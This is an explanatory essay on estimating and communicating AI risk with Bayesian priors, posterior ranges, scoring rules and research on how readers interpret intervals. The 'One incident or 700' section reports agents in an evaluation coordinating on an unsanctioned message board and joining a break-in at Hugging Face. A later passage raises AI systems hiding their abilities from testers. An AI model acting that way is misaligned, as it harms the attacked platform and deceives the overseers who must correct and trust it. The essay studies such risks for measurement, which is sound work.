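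A beta prior with strength 5 roughly fits the modellers' range, and one with strength 15 fits the reviewer's. If we treat the two best guesses as prior means, we can form a simple set of all beta priors with a mean between 0.50 and 0.60 and a strength between 5 and 15. Suppose a security team stages ten independent attacks on typical small companies. The counts below are invented.

| Tests in which the code ran | Posterior range | Width |
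|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.11 |

Six successes in ten staged attacks narrow the range, while eight conflict with the experts' priors and leave it slightly wider than before the tests. After eight successes, the modellers' own prior, with a mean of about 0.55 and strength 5, would give 0.72, and the reviewer's would give 0.68. Eight successes would therefore show that both best guesses were probably too low, but not which expert's confidence was more appropriate.

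### Multiplying bounds along the pathway

The ransomware model has eight steps between breaking in and copying out the stolen data. These are the team's estimates for attackers without useful AI:

| Step | 5th percentile | Best guess | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Run code | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Explore the network | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
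| Reach other machines | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Collect files | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Keep remote control | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Copy the files out | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| **All eight steps** | **0.0018** | **0.080** | **0.47** |

Each probability is conditional on the previous steps having succeeded, so the chance of completing all eight steps is the product of these probabilities. If we treat the percentiles as firm limits, the highest product is about 260 times the lowest, even though the highest value for any one step is at most 4.5 times its lowest.

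The other factors widen the range further. The team estimates that between 1 and 40 groups carry out this kind of attack, and that each makes between 75 and 500 attempts a year. Multiplying all the lowest values gives 0.14 successful data thefts a year, and multiplying all the highest gives about 9,500. The best guesses, which include 10 groups and 200 attempts each, give 160 a year.

Such extremes require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors in the eight steps are independent, beta distributions that roughly match the percentiles give a 90% interval of about 0.01 to 0.16 for the product. SaferAI's simulation makes a similar assumption, because it draws each step separately once it has picked an expert and an AI ability level. This assumption can make the result too precise, because if experts overrate small companies' defences in general, their estimates will be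 too low at every step.

Differences between companies can also mislead an expert who considers each step in isolation. Suppose each step of an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 against the weak half of companies and 0.2 against the strong half. The average is 0.5 per step, and multiplying the averages for eight steps gives 0.004. The true average chance of completing all eight steps is 0.084, about 21 times higher, because nearly all the successful attacks are on weak companies. SaferAI's experts can avoid this error by remembering that an attacker who passes the first step has probably found a weak company, which raises the probability for the second step from 0.5 to 0.68.

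A more informative analysis would use ranges only for the few judgments that experts dispute most. If the chance of running code is 0.62 to 0.73 after the ten invented tests and every other step keeps its best guess, the chance of completing the pathway is 0.10 to 0.12. This range shows the effect of one disagreement and does not limit the total risk. An analyst can repeat the calculation for other disagreements.

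### One incident or 700

Real AI incidents may be harder to count than staged attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

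Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the yearly rate of such incidents from one year of complete records. Unreported incidents would add the detection problem discussed earlier. The analyst's gamma priors have means from 1 to 4 incidents a year, and each prior counts as much as one year of observation. If the break-in counts as one incident, the posterior mean ranges from 1 to 2.5 incidents a year. If each participating agent counts as an incident, it ranges from 350.5 to 352.

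Both ranges are exactly 1.5 wide, so the imprecision does not show that the definition of an incident has changed the answer more than a hundredfold.

A company estimating how often it will face an attack should count one attack. To estimate how likely an agent is to join an attack, a developer needs to count agents, but the 700 agents are not independent evidence because they took part in the same evaluation and could influence one another through the message board.

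Survey statisticians allow for this kind of dependence with an effective sample size. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two agents, 1,200 agents provide about as much information as 1,200/(1 + 1,199ρ) independent ones. The next table applies this formula to the earlier experts' priors for an AI agent, with means from 0.01 to 0.05 and strengths from 10 to 100. The calculations assume that the 700 were among the 1,200 and keep the proportion that joined at 700/1,200, or 58%.

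| Correlation between agents | Effective number of agents | Posterior range for joining an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 0.29 to 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.01 removes more than 90% of the evidence. An analyst cannot estimate the correlation from one event, since 58% of agents might join every time, or all of them might join in some evaluations and none in others. The estimate would require results from many similar evaluations, including those in which nothing happened. Without them, the only defensible range is 0.02 to 0.58.

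### Evidence from earlier models

Independent trials may still test different systems. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 later solved 55%. Pooling their results would produce an estimate that describes neither model. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring benchmarks to incident reports, which are scarce and may provide little information about new models.

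An analyst can give old results less weight. Suppose the AI agent completed its 20 trials without a failure and the developer then released a new version. If each old trial counts in full, the posterior range for the failure rate is 0.003 to 0.042. If each counts as half a trial, the range is 0.005 to 0.045, and if the old trials count for nothing, the range returns to the prior range of 0.01 to 0.05. An analyst who cannot justify a weight should report 0.003 to 0.05, so the old trials no longer lower the upper end.

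Even this range assumes that the experts' original opinion still applies to the new version. A more capable agent might make fewer mistakes but find more ways to cause harm, which could push its failure rate above 5%. Updates to driverless-car software raise the same problem, but they may change the system much less than a new AI model does.

### What researchers and regulators ask for

Risk researchers want uncertainty stated more clearly and models updated regularly, but they have not agreed on a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists validating risk models, updating them and tracking assumptions among the field's open questions. It also calls for independent evaluation and for institutions that can maintain the models over time. It criticises much of the work on catastrophic AI risk for expressing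 uncertainty through scenario descriptions instead of explicit probabilities.

Jackson and colleagues see Bayesian networks as one way to update estimates when new benchmark results, security tests or incidents arrive, but note that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. They also discuss Wisakanto and colleagues' probabilistic risk assessment for AI, in which assessors place risks in broad bands and document their assumptions. Because assessors choose these bands directly, the bands are not posterior ranges.

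In SaferAI's papers, Murray and colleagues call for separate models for rare, extremely damaging attacks, because experts find it hard to include these in an average. They add that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount to a single expected value. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest recording predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, so that the results can prove the models wrong.

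They also want future models to include the chance that tests underestimate an AI system's abilities, because the testers made too little effort or the system hid what it could do. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others, since it would make every risk model too optimistic at once. A set of priors could represent this chance without assigning it a precise probability. In an invented example, expected damage is 1 unit if the tests are accurate and 10 if they missed an important ability. If the chance of a miss could be anything from 0 to 0.3, expected damage is between 1 and 3.7 units.

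Jackson and colleagues report that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend that developers assess large-scale risks, but largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. By this account, none of these documents requires an interval estimate, and a developer who reports one can choose the set of priors behind it.

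## How people read probability ranges

A developer who reports a range chooses its wording as well as the priors behind it. Suppose the AI agent's developer announces, after four failures in 20 trials, that the failure rate is "between 4% and 15%". Readers cannot tell from those words what kind of range it is. The developer could print any of these:

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | Spread of expert opinion: the experts' estimates before the trials |
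| 3% to 14% | 95% credible interval under the central prior, with mean 0.03 and strength 55 |
| 4% to 15% | Posterior range: the lowest and highest estimates across the set of priors |

The last two ranges are almost the same here, but this is a coincidence, since only the credible interval comes with a probability of containing the true failure rate.

### Words and numbers in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, assigns fixed numerical meanings to phrases such as "very likely", which means a probability above 90%. A team led by the psychologist David Budescu showed IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries and asked what probability the IPCC meant. Fordham University reported that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct answers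 for the most extreme phrases.

Only 40% of people gave answers that matched the IPCC's definitions, even when they could see the numbers, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told the journalists that some people may have let their own views about the climate influence their answers, although they were instructed not to.

Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors narrow the standard range when their data allow it, for example by writing "likely (65%-75%)" where the default is 60% to 85%. Another approach is to base the definitions on how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) found in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that readers understood such definitions better than those of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence bodies.

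No single phrase would suit the AI agent's range of 4% to 15%. On the European Food Safety Authority's scale, which Teigen (2022) reprints in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, that range includes parts of "extremely unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Choosing one of these would hide most of the disagreement between the priors.

### The shape readers see inside a range

In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) report three studies of how people think probability is spread within a range. People saw a range without further explanation and chose one of three descriptions: all values equally likely, middle values more likely, or extreme values more likely. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the first two answers were about equally common, and only a small percentage chose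 the third. People who were better with numbers more often chose the middle, and adding a best estimate also led more people to choose it.

An older study by Johnson and Slovic suggests that some readers put most of the probability at one end of the range, which none of the three descriptions do. They told a convenience sample of Americans that a chemical in drinking water carried a cancer risk that was most likely 1 in a million, but could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

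In two further studies, reported in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's motives and worldviews affected how likely they thought the different values in a range were, even after accounting for their skill with numbers. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Without an explanation, an AI company's supporters might read "4% to 15%" as roughly 4%, and its critics as roughly 15%.

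The stated probability of an interval also affects the shape of the distribution people infer from it. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 American students rainfall forecasts for invented towns. Each student saw a 60%, a 75%, a 90% and a 95% interval, with widths chosen so that all four implied the same bell curve. The students estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The table shows how many students' answers best fitted each distribution shape.

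| Interval shown | Bell curve | More sharply peaked | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79 | 83 | 32 |
| 75% | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90% | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95% | 38 | 62 | 94 |

The correct chance of rainfall within 6 inches of the average was 68%. Students whose answers fitted a flat distribution put it at about 48% on average after seeing a 95% interval. Students with high maths scores were more likely to give such answers than those with low scores (52% against 35%), which seems to conflict with Dieckmann and colleagues' finding about numeracy. Each classification is based on only three answers, so the overall trend is more reliable than the exact counts.

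Adding a best estimate or drawing the curve can help people read a credible interval. But a posterior range from a set of priors has no correct curve, because generalized Bayes' rule doesn't assign weights to the priors. Someone who assumed that all values between 4.2% and 15.0% were equally likely would conclude that the agent has a 93% chance of exceeding the company's 5% limit. Nothing in the set supports that number, and assuming a bell curve would produce another unsupported number.

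Readers also tend to treat the ends of a range as sharp limits. Teigen reports that people usually count any outcome inside a range as correctly predicted and any outcome outside it as a miss, whatever confidence the forecaster attached to it. They would probably be baffled by the agent's range, which stops at 15% even though the agent failed in 20% of its trials.

### Wide ranges and apparent ignorance

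A forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35°C and 35°C is almost certain to be right, but the range is too wide to help a visitor decide what to pack. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) called this a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and ran three studies in which people ranked estimates. Readers sometimes prefer a narrow range that misses the true value to a wide one that contains it.

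In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues tested this preference in five experiments with 923 students and online workers. In a typical question, one team of scientists predicted warming of 1.1°C to 6.4°C and another predicted 2.2°C to 5.4°C. The wide forecast is at least as likely to be right, because it includes every value in the narrow one. Yet only about 40% of people chose the wide forecast when asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, while most chose it when asked which conveyed more uncertainty.

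Across both kinds of question, 45% of people treated the narrow range as more certain, and 26% treated the wide one that way. In one experiment, people also rated the team with the narrow range as slightly more expert. This gives a developer who wants to look competent a reason to narrow the range by leaving priors out of the set.

Stating an interval's probability helps readers judge how certain it is. In another study by Teigen and colleagues, most people judged a wide interval with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability. Løhre and colleagues suggest giving readers both kinds of interval, although they admit that this complicates the message. Neither remedy can be applied directly to a posterior range, because it has no probability attached.

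### Trust in numbers and their sources

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

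The next table combines the four experiments and gives each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual answers typically vary. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.8 large.

| Compared with an estimate alone | Adding a numerical range | Adding a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
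| Trust in the source | about 0 | −0.21 |

A numerical range did little harm to trust in the number, but a vague sentence noticeably reduced it. The same was broadly true for migration figures, a more divisive subject, and people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a live article about unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain (by 0.19 standard deviations) than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much. In a later survey experiment with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

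In the third online experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with or without a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Adding the range had no significant effect on trust in the number. But when the text gave the range without the 116,000, trust fell by more than a third of a standard deviation. A posterior range comes without a central value, so it resembles the version that people trusted less.

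In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Participants in the study by Løhre and colleagues did notice width, but they had two ranges to compare. Someone who sees only "4% to 15%" may not realise that the range is wide, or that it was much narrower before the trials.

People also act on advice that includes a range. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, mostly about sports results. Participants made a forecast, saw an adviser's best guess, and then usually chose which one to submit for a possible bonus. Some also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In all but one study, people followed the advice more when it included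 an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The adviser always gave a best guess, so these studies don't show how people treat a range alone.

How advisers express uncertainty seems to matter more than whether they express it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 people, who marked down advisers for saying they were "not sure" but not for giving ranges or numerical probabilities. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, which is that people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

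### Evidence from officials and analysts

The experiments on shape and trust used students, online workers and other members of the public. Research on professionals is less direct. The study closest to a test of posterior ranges is Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), which reports survey experiments with 223 national security officials. They separate the probability of a claim from three aspects of an analyst's confidence in it: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. They measure reliability by how much a judgment still depends on the analyst's prior beliefs, which is close to what a posterior range measures. Each aspect separately influenced how the officials evaluated high-stakes decisions.

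A case from 2007 shows why the distinction matters. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a building in the Syrian desert was surely part of a weapons programme. But Hayden had found no other parts of the programme, so he gave the judgment only "low confidence". Bush decided not to bomb the site.

Friedman and Zeckhauser did not test whether officials can tell a posterior range from a credible interval, and neither did any of the experiments with lay readers. None of these experiments tested judges or safety engineers, or used an estimate of AI risk. Any claim about how a regulator would read the agent's range would therefore be a guess.

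Numerical probabilities seem to affect officials' decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities instead of vague words were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence.

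A larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), tested how well officials make estimates, which is a different skill from reading them. The 1,894 military and civilian officials judged how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. They were about as overconfident as the public who took the same survey, which gives little reason to expect officials to read ranges better. Two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

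Teigen describes a study in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Their ranges were equally wide whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. An expert's "90% interval" may therefore mean little unless someone has checked that expert's record.

### Writing an interval estimate

The developer could describe the result badly like this:

> The agent's failure risk is uncertain, but it is likely to be less than 15%.

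Words like "uncertain" and "likely" can reduce trust or be misinterpreted. Numerical ranges also affect readers. For example, "less than 15%" directs their attention to low values. Teigen describes an experiment in which people had to explain a forecast about a glacier shrinking to half its size. Some read that the chance was "over 30%" and others that it was "under 50%", though both phrases could describe the same forecast. Those who read "over 30%" mostly gave reasons why the glacier would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down.

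A better version is longer:

> The agent failed in 4 of 20 trials. Before the trials, our experts expected it to fail on 1% to 5% of tasks. Our central estimate is now 8%, but it could be as low as 4% or as high as 15%, depending on which expert we start from and how much weight we give that opinion. That range is not a margin of error. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%. If the next 20 trials had no failures, our estimates would range from 4% to 9%.

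Readers can compare the new range with the earlier one. The range from 1% to 30% is the union of the 95% credible intervals across the set of priors, which keeps doubt about the failure rate separate from disagreement about the prior. The last sentence follows Lewis (2023), who argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* against rounding a 12% estimate to "10%" or "pretty unlikely" just to show that it is a guess. A forecaster can keep the number and explain how easily new evidence would change it.

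The central estimate is the most debatable part because it comes from the central prior, and an analyst who thinks no prior deserves special treatment should leave it out. Readers may then trust the range less, and many will probably supply their own middle value. The midpoint of the range is nearly 10%, higher than the central prior's estimate.

A chart can avoid this problem by showing the two most extreme posteriors as separate curves instead of drawing a single curve over the whole range. The choice of chart also needs testing, because in *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, the type of chart affected how likely people thought values outside the range were.

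Nobody has tested the longer wording on readers, but one way to check whether it works would be to ask them how likely it is that the true failure rate is above 15%. Someone who mistook the posterior range for a 95% credible interval would probably answer 2% or 3%, while the most pessimistic posterior in the set gives about 45%.

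## Whether an interval is more honest than a single posterior

After the AI agent fails four of 20 trials, its developer could report a failure rate of 8%, from the central prior, or a range of 4% to 15%, from all the experts' priors. People who prefer the range often call it more honest. They may mean that it reports what the analyst believes, that it doesn't hide arbitrary choices, that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or that the analyst has nothing to gain by reporting something else. An estimate can be honest in some of these senses but not others.

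Whether an interval is more honest than a single posterior depends on what the analyst believes. An analyst who holds a single probability but reports a range to look modest misstates their belief, and so does one who is torn between several priors but reports one number.

O'Hagan and Oakley, who accept only probability, blame the questioning instead. They object that fitting a convenient distribution to an expert's few statements forces the expert's beliefs into a particular shape. On their view, the expert has one distribution, and a range reflects only the interviewer's incomplete knowledge of it. Levi would reply that no interview can extract a number that the evidence does not support. In the AI agent case, the experts also disagree with one another, so even perfect interviews would leave the developer with several distributions.

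### The argument from arbitrary priors

The main argument for intervals is about hidden choices. It has three premises:

1. When data are sparse, the posterior depends heavily on the prior.
2. The evidence does not single out one prior.
3. A single number gives readers no sign of this.

The conclusion is that a single number passes off the analyst's choice as a finding.

The first premise holds for the agent's 20 trials, although it would hardly hold after 1,000.

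The second premise is plausible for new technology. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, notes that statisticians still have no consensus on which default prior, if any, is right. The premise is weaker where there is a long record of similar cases, as there is for crashes by human drivers.

The third premise is the weakest because it concerns the report, not the method. A developer who publishes 8%, the prior behind it and the results under a few other priors has hidden nothing. The argument therefore shows that analysts should disclose how much their result depends on the prior, but not that they must represent their beliefs as sets of priors.

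Critics also object that the ends of an interval are exact and arbitrary. The experts' set requires four numbers, compared with two for a single beta prior, and the choice of these numbers can decide the outcome. After 20 trials without a failure, the upper end is 0.042. If the highest prior mean had been 0.06 instead of 0.05, the upper end would have been 0.050, exactly the company's limit.

A defender of intervals can reply that a set of priors only has to be wide enough, whereas a single prior has to be right. An analyst who can't decide between 0.05 and 0.06 can use 0.06, which gives the wider set. This is a fair reply to small doubts, but an analyst who widens the set at every doubt ends up unable to learn from data. Even the near-ignorance models require a choice of s.

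### Weighting the priors

A *hierarchical prior* expresses doubt about the prior as a further probability distribution. Suppose the developer gives equal weight to the four most extreme combinations of the experts' opinions. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as well as the priors:

| Prior mean | Prior strength | Posterior mean after four failures | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
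| 0.05 | 10 | 0.150 | 25% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.075 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.137 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.042 | 25% | 1% |

The weighted average is 0.123. A developer who publishes this table shows as much disagreement as one who publishes the interval, and also shows that the trials count strongly against the prior behind the lowest estimate. The average still depends on the starting weights, and falls to 0.098 if the two strong priors share 80% of the starting weight.

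The doubt also disappears when someone uses a hierarchical prior to predict a single event. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, cites a result by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen that a program whose probabilities are uncertain should use their mean when processing one case. For the agent's next task, the hierarchical prior gives the same answer as a failure rate known to be exactly 12.3%. The answers differ only for predictions about several tasks. The chance that the next two both fail is 1.9% under the hierarchical prior and 1.5% at the known rate.

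As with the earlier mixture of priors, the case for a hierarchical prior depends on whether anyone can defend the weights.

### Why ordinary scores reward false precision

Intervals are also hard to prove wrong. No record of events could discredit a forecaster who always says "between 0 and 1". Forecasters who give single probabilities can be held to account with a *scoring rule*, which sets a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. The best-known example, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the agent will fail with probability 0.08, but reports r, expects a penalty of

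0.08(1 − r)² + 0.92r² = (r − 0.08)² + 0.0736.

This is lowest when r is 0.08. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if an honest report always has a lower expected penalty than any other report.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, looked for a similar rule for intervals. They first scored the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't, but then a forecast of 0 to 1 always gets a penalty of zero. They then tried adding the interval's width to the penalty. Under this rule, a forecast of 0.25 to 0.75 gets a penalty of 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happens, while a forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25. Someone who believes the interval should therefore report 0.5.

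They proved that no continuous rule with a single number as its score can be strictly proper for intervals. The reason is that each forecast has only two possible penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. As a single-number forecast rises from 0 to 1, its penalty if the event happens falls and its penalty if the event doesn't happen rises. For any interval, we can look for the single number that has the same penalty if the event happens, and then compare the penalties if it doesn't:

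- If the single number's penalty is no higher, someone who believes the interval has no reason to report it.
- If the single number's penalty is higher, someone who believes that number does at least as well by reporting the interval.

Either way, the rule fails to reward at least one forecaster for being honest. If no single-number forecast has a matching penalty, the same problem arises with a forecast of 0 or 1.

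Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid this result by scoring each end of the interval separately and using the second score only to break ties in the first. This rewards honesty in forecasters who follow maximin. Adding the two scores removes this incentive, because someone with no idea of the probability would be penalized 2 for reporting "0 to 1" but only 1.5 for reporting 0.5. Since money and reputation add up, it is hard to see how an employer could use the method.

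In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a version of the theorem against James Joyce, who holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should sometimes be imprecise. They argue that he must give up one of these views. But one could instead conclude that a single score is too crude a measure of accuracy for a belief expressed as an interval.

Betting creates the opposite incentive. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who must post buying and selling prices for a bet against an opponent who already knows the result. The only safe choice is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, so even a person with firm opinions has a reason to look completely ignorant.

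They propose asking which single-number forecasts a person would find acceptable under an ordinary strictly proper score. The answer depends on the person's decision rule:

- Under E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the person's set.
- Under maximality, they also include everything between those probabilities.
- Under maximin, there is only one. With the Brier score, it is the number in the person's range closest to 0.5.

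A cautious forecaster whose range for the agent was 0.042 to 0.150 would therefore report exactly 0.150 and seem to have no doubts about the prior. The method also seems to rely on people volunteering every forecast they find acceptable, since only one can be scored.

### Scores based on decisions

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that nobody can score an imprecise forecast without knowing its purpose. They score it by the losses of someone who uses it to make a maximin choice. They also allow the events to come from several distributions, like tosses of a coin whose bias keeps changing, and take the average loss under the least favourable distribution.

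With this score, no forecast beats the true set, but others can tie with it. In the deployment decision, a range of 0.042 to 0.150 and a single probability of 0.150 both lead a maximin developer to delay, so they receive the same score. But Fröhlich and Williamson prove that every incorrect set scores strictly worse than the true set in at least one decision.

Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration in terms of insurance. The forecaster insures the decision-maker against losses from acting on the forecast, and charges a premium equal to the expected loss that the forecast implies. A calibrated forecaster breaks even in the long run. With single probabilities, the best-scoring forecast is also calibrated. With sets of probabilities, they find a case in which the best-scoring forecast makes the premium too low, so a forecast can lead to the best decisions while understating their risk.

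In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) propose paying the forecaster a share of the decision-maker's gains. The decision-maker also has to say how they will turn a range into one probability. Under a fixed rule, different ranges can have the same effect, as 0.04 to 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.14 do if the decision-maker always uses the midpoint. The decision-maker therefore announces a lottery over different weightings of the two ends and draws one after receiving the forecast. A mistake at either end then lowers the forecaster's expected payment, and Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting score is strictly proper.

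The method avoids the impossibility theorem because the forecaster judges each possible draw with the decision-maker's weights, so never has to choose with an unresolved set. The method requires a different best action for each probability. A developer who can only deploy or delay, and who breaks even at 0.05, would delay whether the range was 0.06 to 0.15 or 0.07 to 0.14, so the payment could not distinguish the two ranges. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest earlier work on scoring sets as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational procedure.

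An AI developer may also be able to manipulate the evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies regulators who see only test results and want to make the market unprofitable for developers who break the rules, but not for those who comply. The paper proves that regulators can do this exactly when the forbidden distributions of results form a credal set.

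Checklists often forbid two models but allow a random mixture of them. Suppose a model must fail on less than 5% of coding tasks and less than 5% of reading tasks. One model fails on 8% of coding tasks and no reading tasks, and another does the reverse. Each breaks the rule, but a service that picks between them with equal probability for each task fails on 4% of each kind and passes. An interval estimate would not stop the service from passing, because this credal set describes what a regulator forbids rather than what anyone believes.

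### False confidence

An analyst with no reason to mislead can still use a method that often misleads. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) gives an example. Operators estimate the paths of two satellites from noisy tracking data and calculate the probability that they will collide. Poor data spread the probability for the satellites' relative position over a large region, but a collision requires them to be within a few metres of each other, so beyond a certain point worse data make a collision look less likely.

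Suppose the standard deviation of the error in two satellites' relative position is ten times their combined radius. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the calculated probability of a collision is only 1 − exp(−1/200) = 0.005. The operator will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the tracking data show.

A lower alarm threshold helps only if the data are good. A team at NASA Goddard treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. The table shows how often that threshold would flag two satellites on course for a direct collision.

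| Position error ÷ combined radius | Highest possible collision probability | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0050 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 65% |
| 34 | 0.00043 | 0% |

The *false confidence theorem* generalises the example. If the posterior is a continuous distribution, then for any level of belief and any probability, both below 100%, some false statement will receive at least that much belief with at least that probability. To prove this, Balch and colleagues draw an interval around the true value, so small that the posterior will almost certainly give it very little probability. The false statement that the true value is outside this interval then receives nearly all the belief.

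Critics call such statements trivial. In the AI agent example, few people would care whether the failure rate lies outside 4.99% to 5.01%. Martin replies that the problem also affects ordinary-looking hypotheses, and "these satellites will not collide" clearly matters. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) finds the same effect in a problem related to Fieller's theorem, which concerns the ratio of two unknown averages. Analysts therefore have to check whether the statements they care about are affected.

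A better Bayesian reply is that the calculated probability is right on average if the prior matches how often satellites really collide. Of 1,000 encounters with a calculated probability of 0.005, about five will then end in a collision. Yet the operator will have been 99.5% confident of safety in each of those five cases. Whether being right on average is good enough depends on trusting the prior, and a new AI system has no long record to check it against.

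An interval can still produce false confidence, because it can be so narrow that it behaves like a single number. Balch and colleagues adopt a stricter condition from Martin and Liu. If a statement is false, the chance that the data will put the lower end of its probability interval at 1 − α or above must be at most α.

Ordinary confidence regions meet this condition. Operators could draw a 99.9% region around each satellite's estimated position, allow for the satellites' sizes, and move one satellite whenever the regions overlap. This would keep the chance of a collision below 0.23%. An overlap shows only that a collision is still plausible, so prudent operators would usually collect more data before moving a satellite.

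### Coverage of an updated set of priors

*Coverage* is how often a method's intervals contain the true value in repeated use. Generalized Bayes' rule does not guarantee any particular coverage. A posterior range has no stated probability to compare with its coverage, so the next table shows the coverage of the union of the 95% credible intervals after 20 trials, at several true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Central prior | Union over the experts' priors | Jeffreys prior |
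|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 61% | 88% | 96% |
| 20% | 3% | 93% | 96% |
| 30% | under 1% | 76% | 95% |

Every method does well if the experts are right. If they are badly wrong, the central prior's "95%" interval almost never contains the true value, and the union does much better but can still fall well short of 95%. The single Jeffreys prior has the best coverage at the higher rates because it doesn't use the experts' judgments. In this example, coverage depends less on using a set of priors than on how much weight the priors carry relative to the data.

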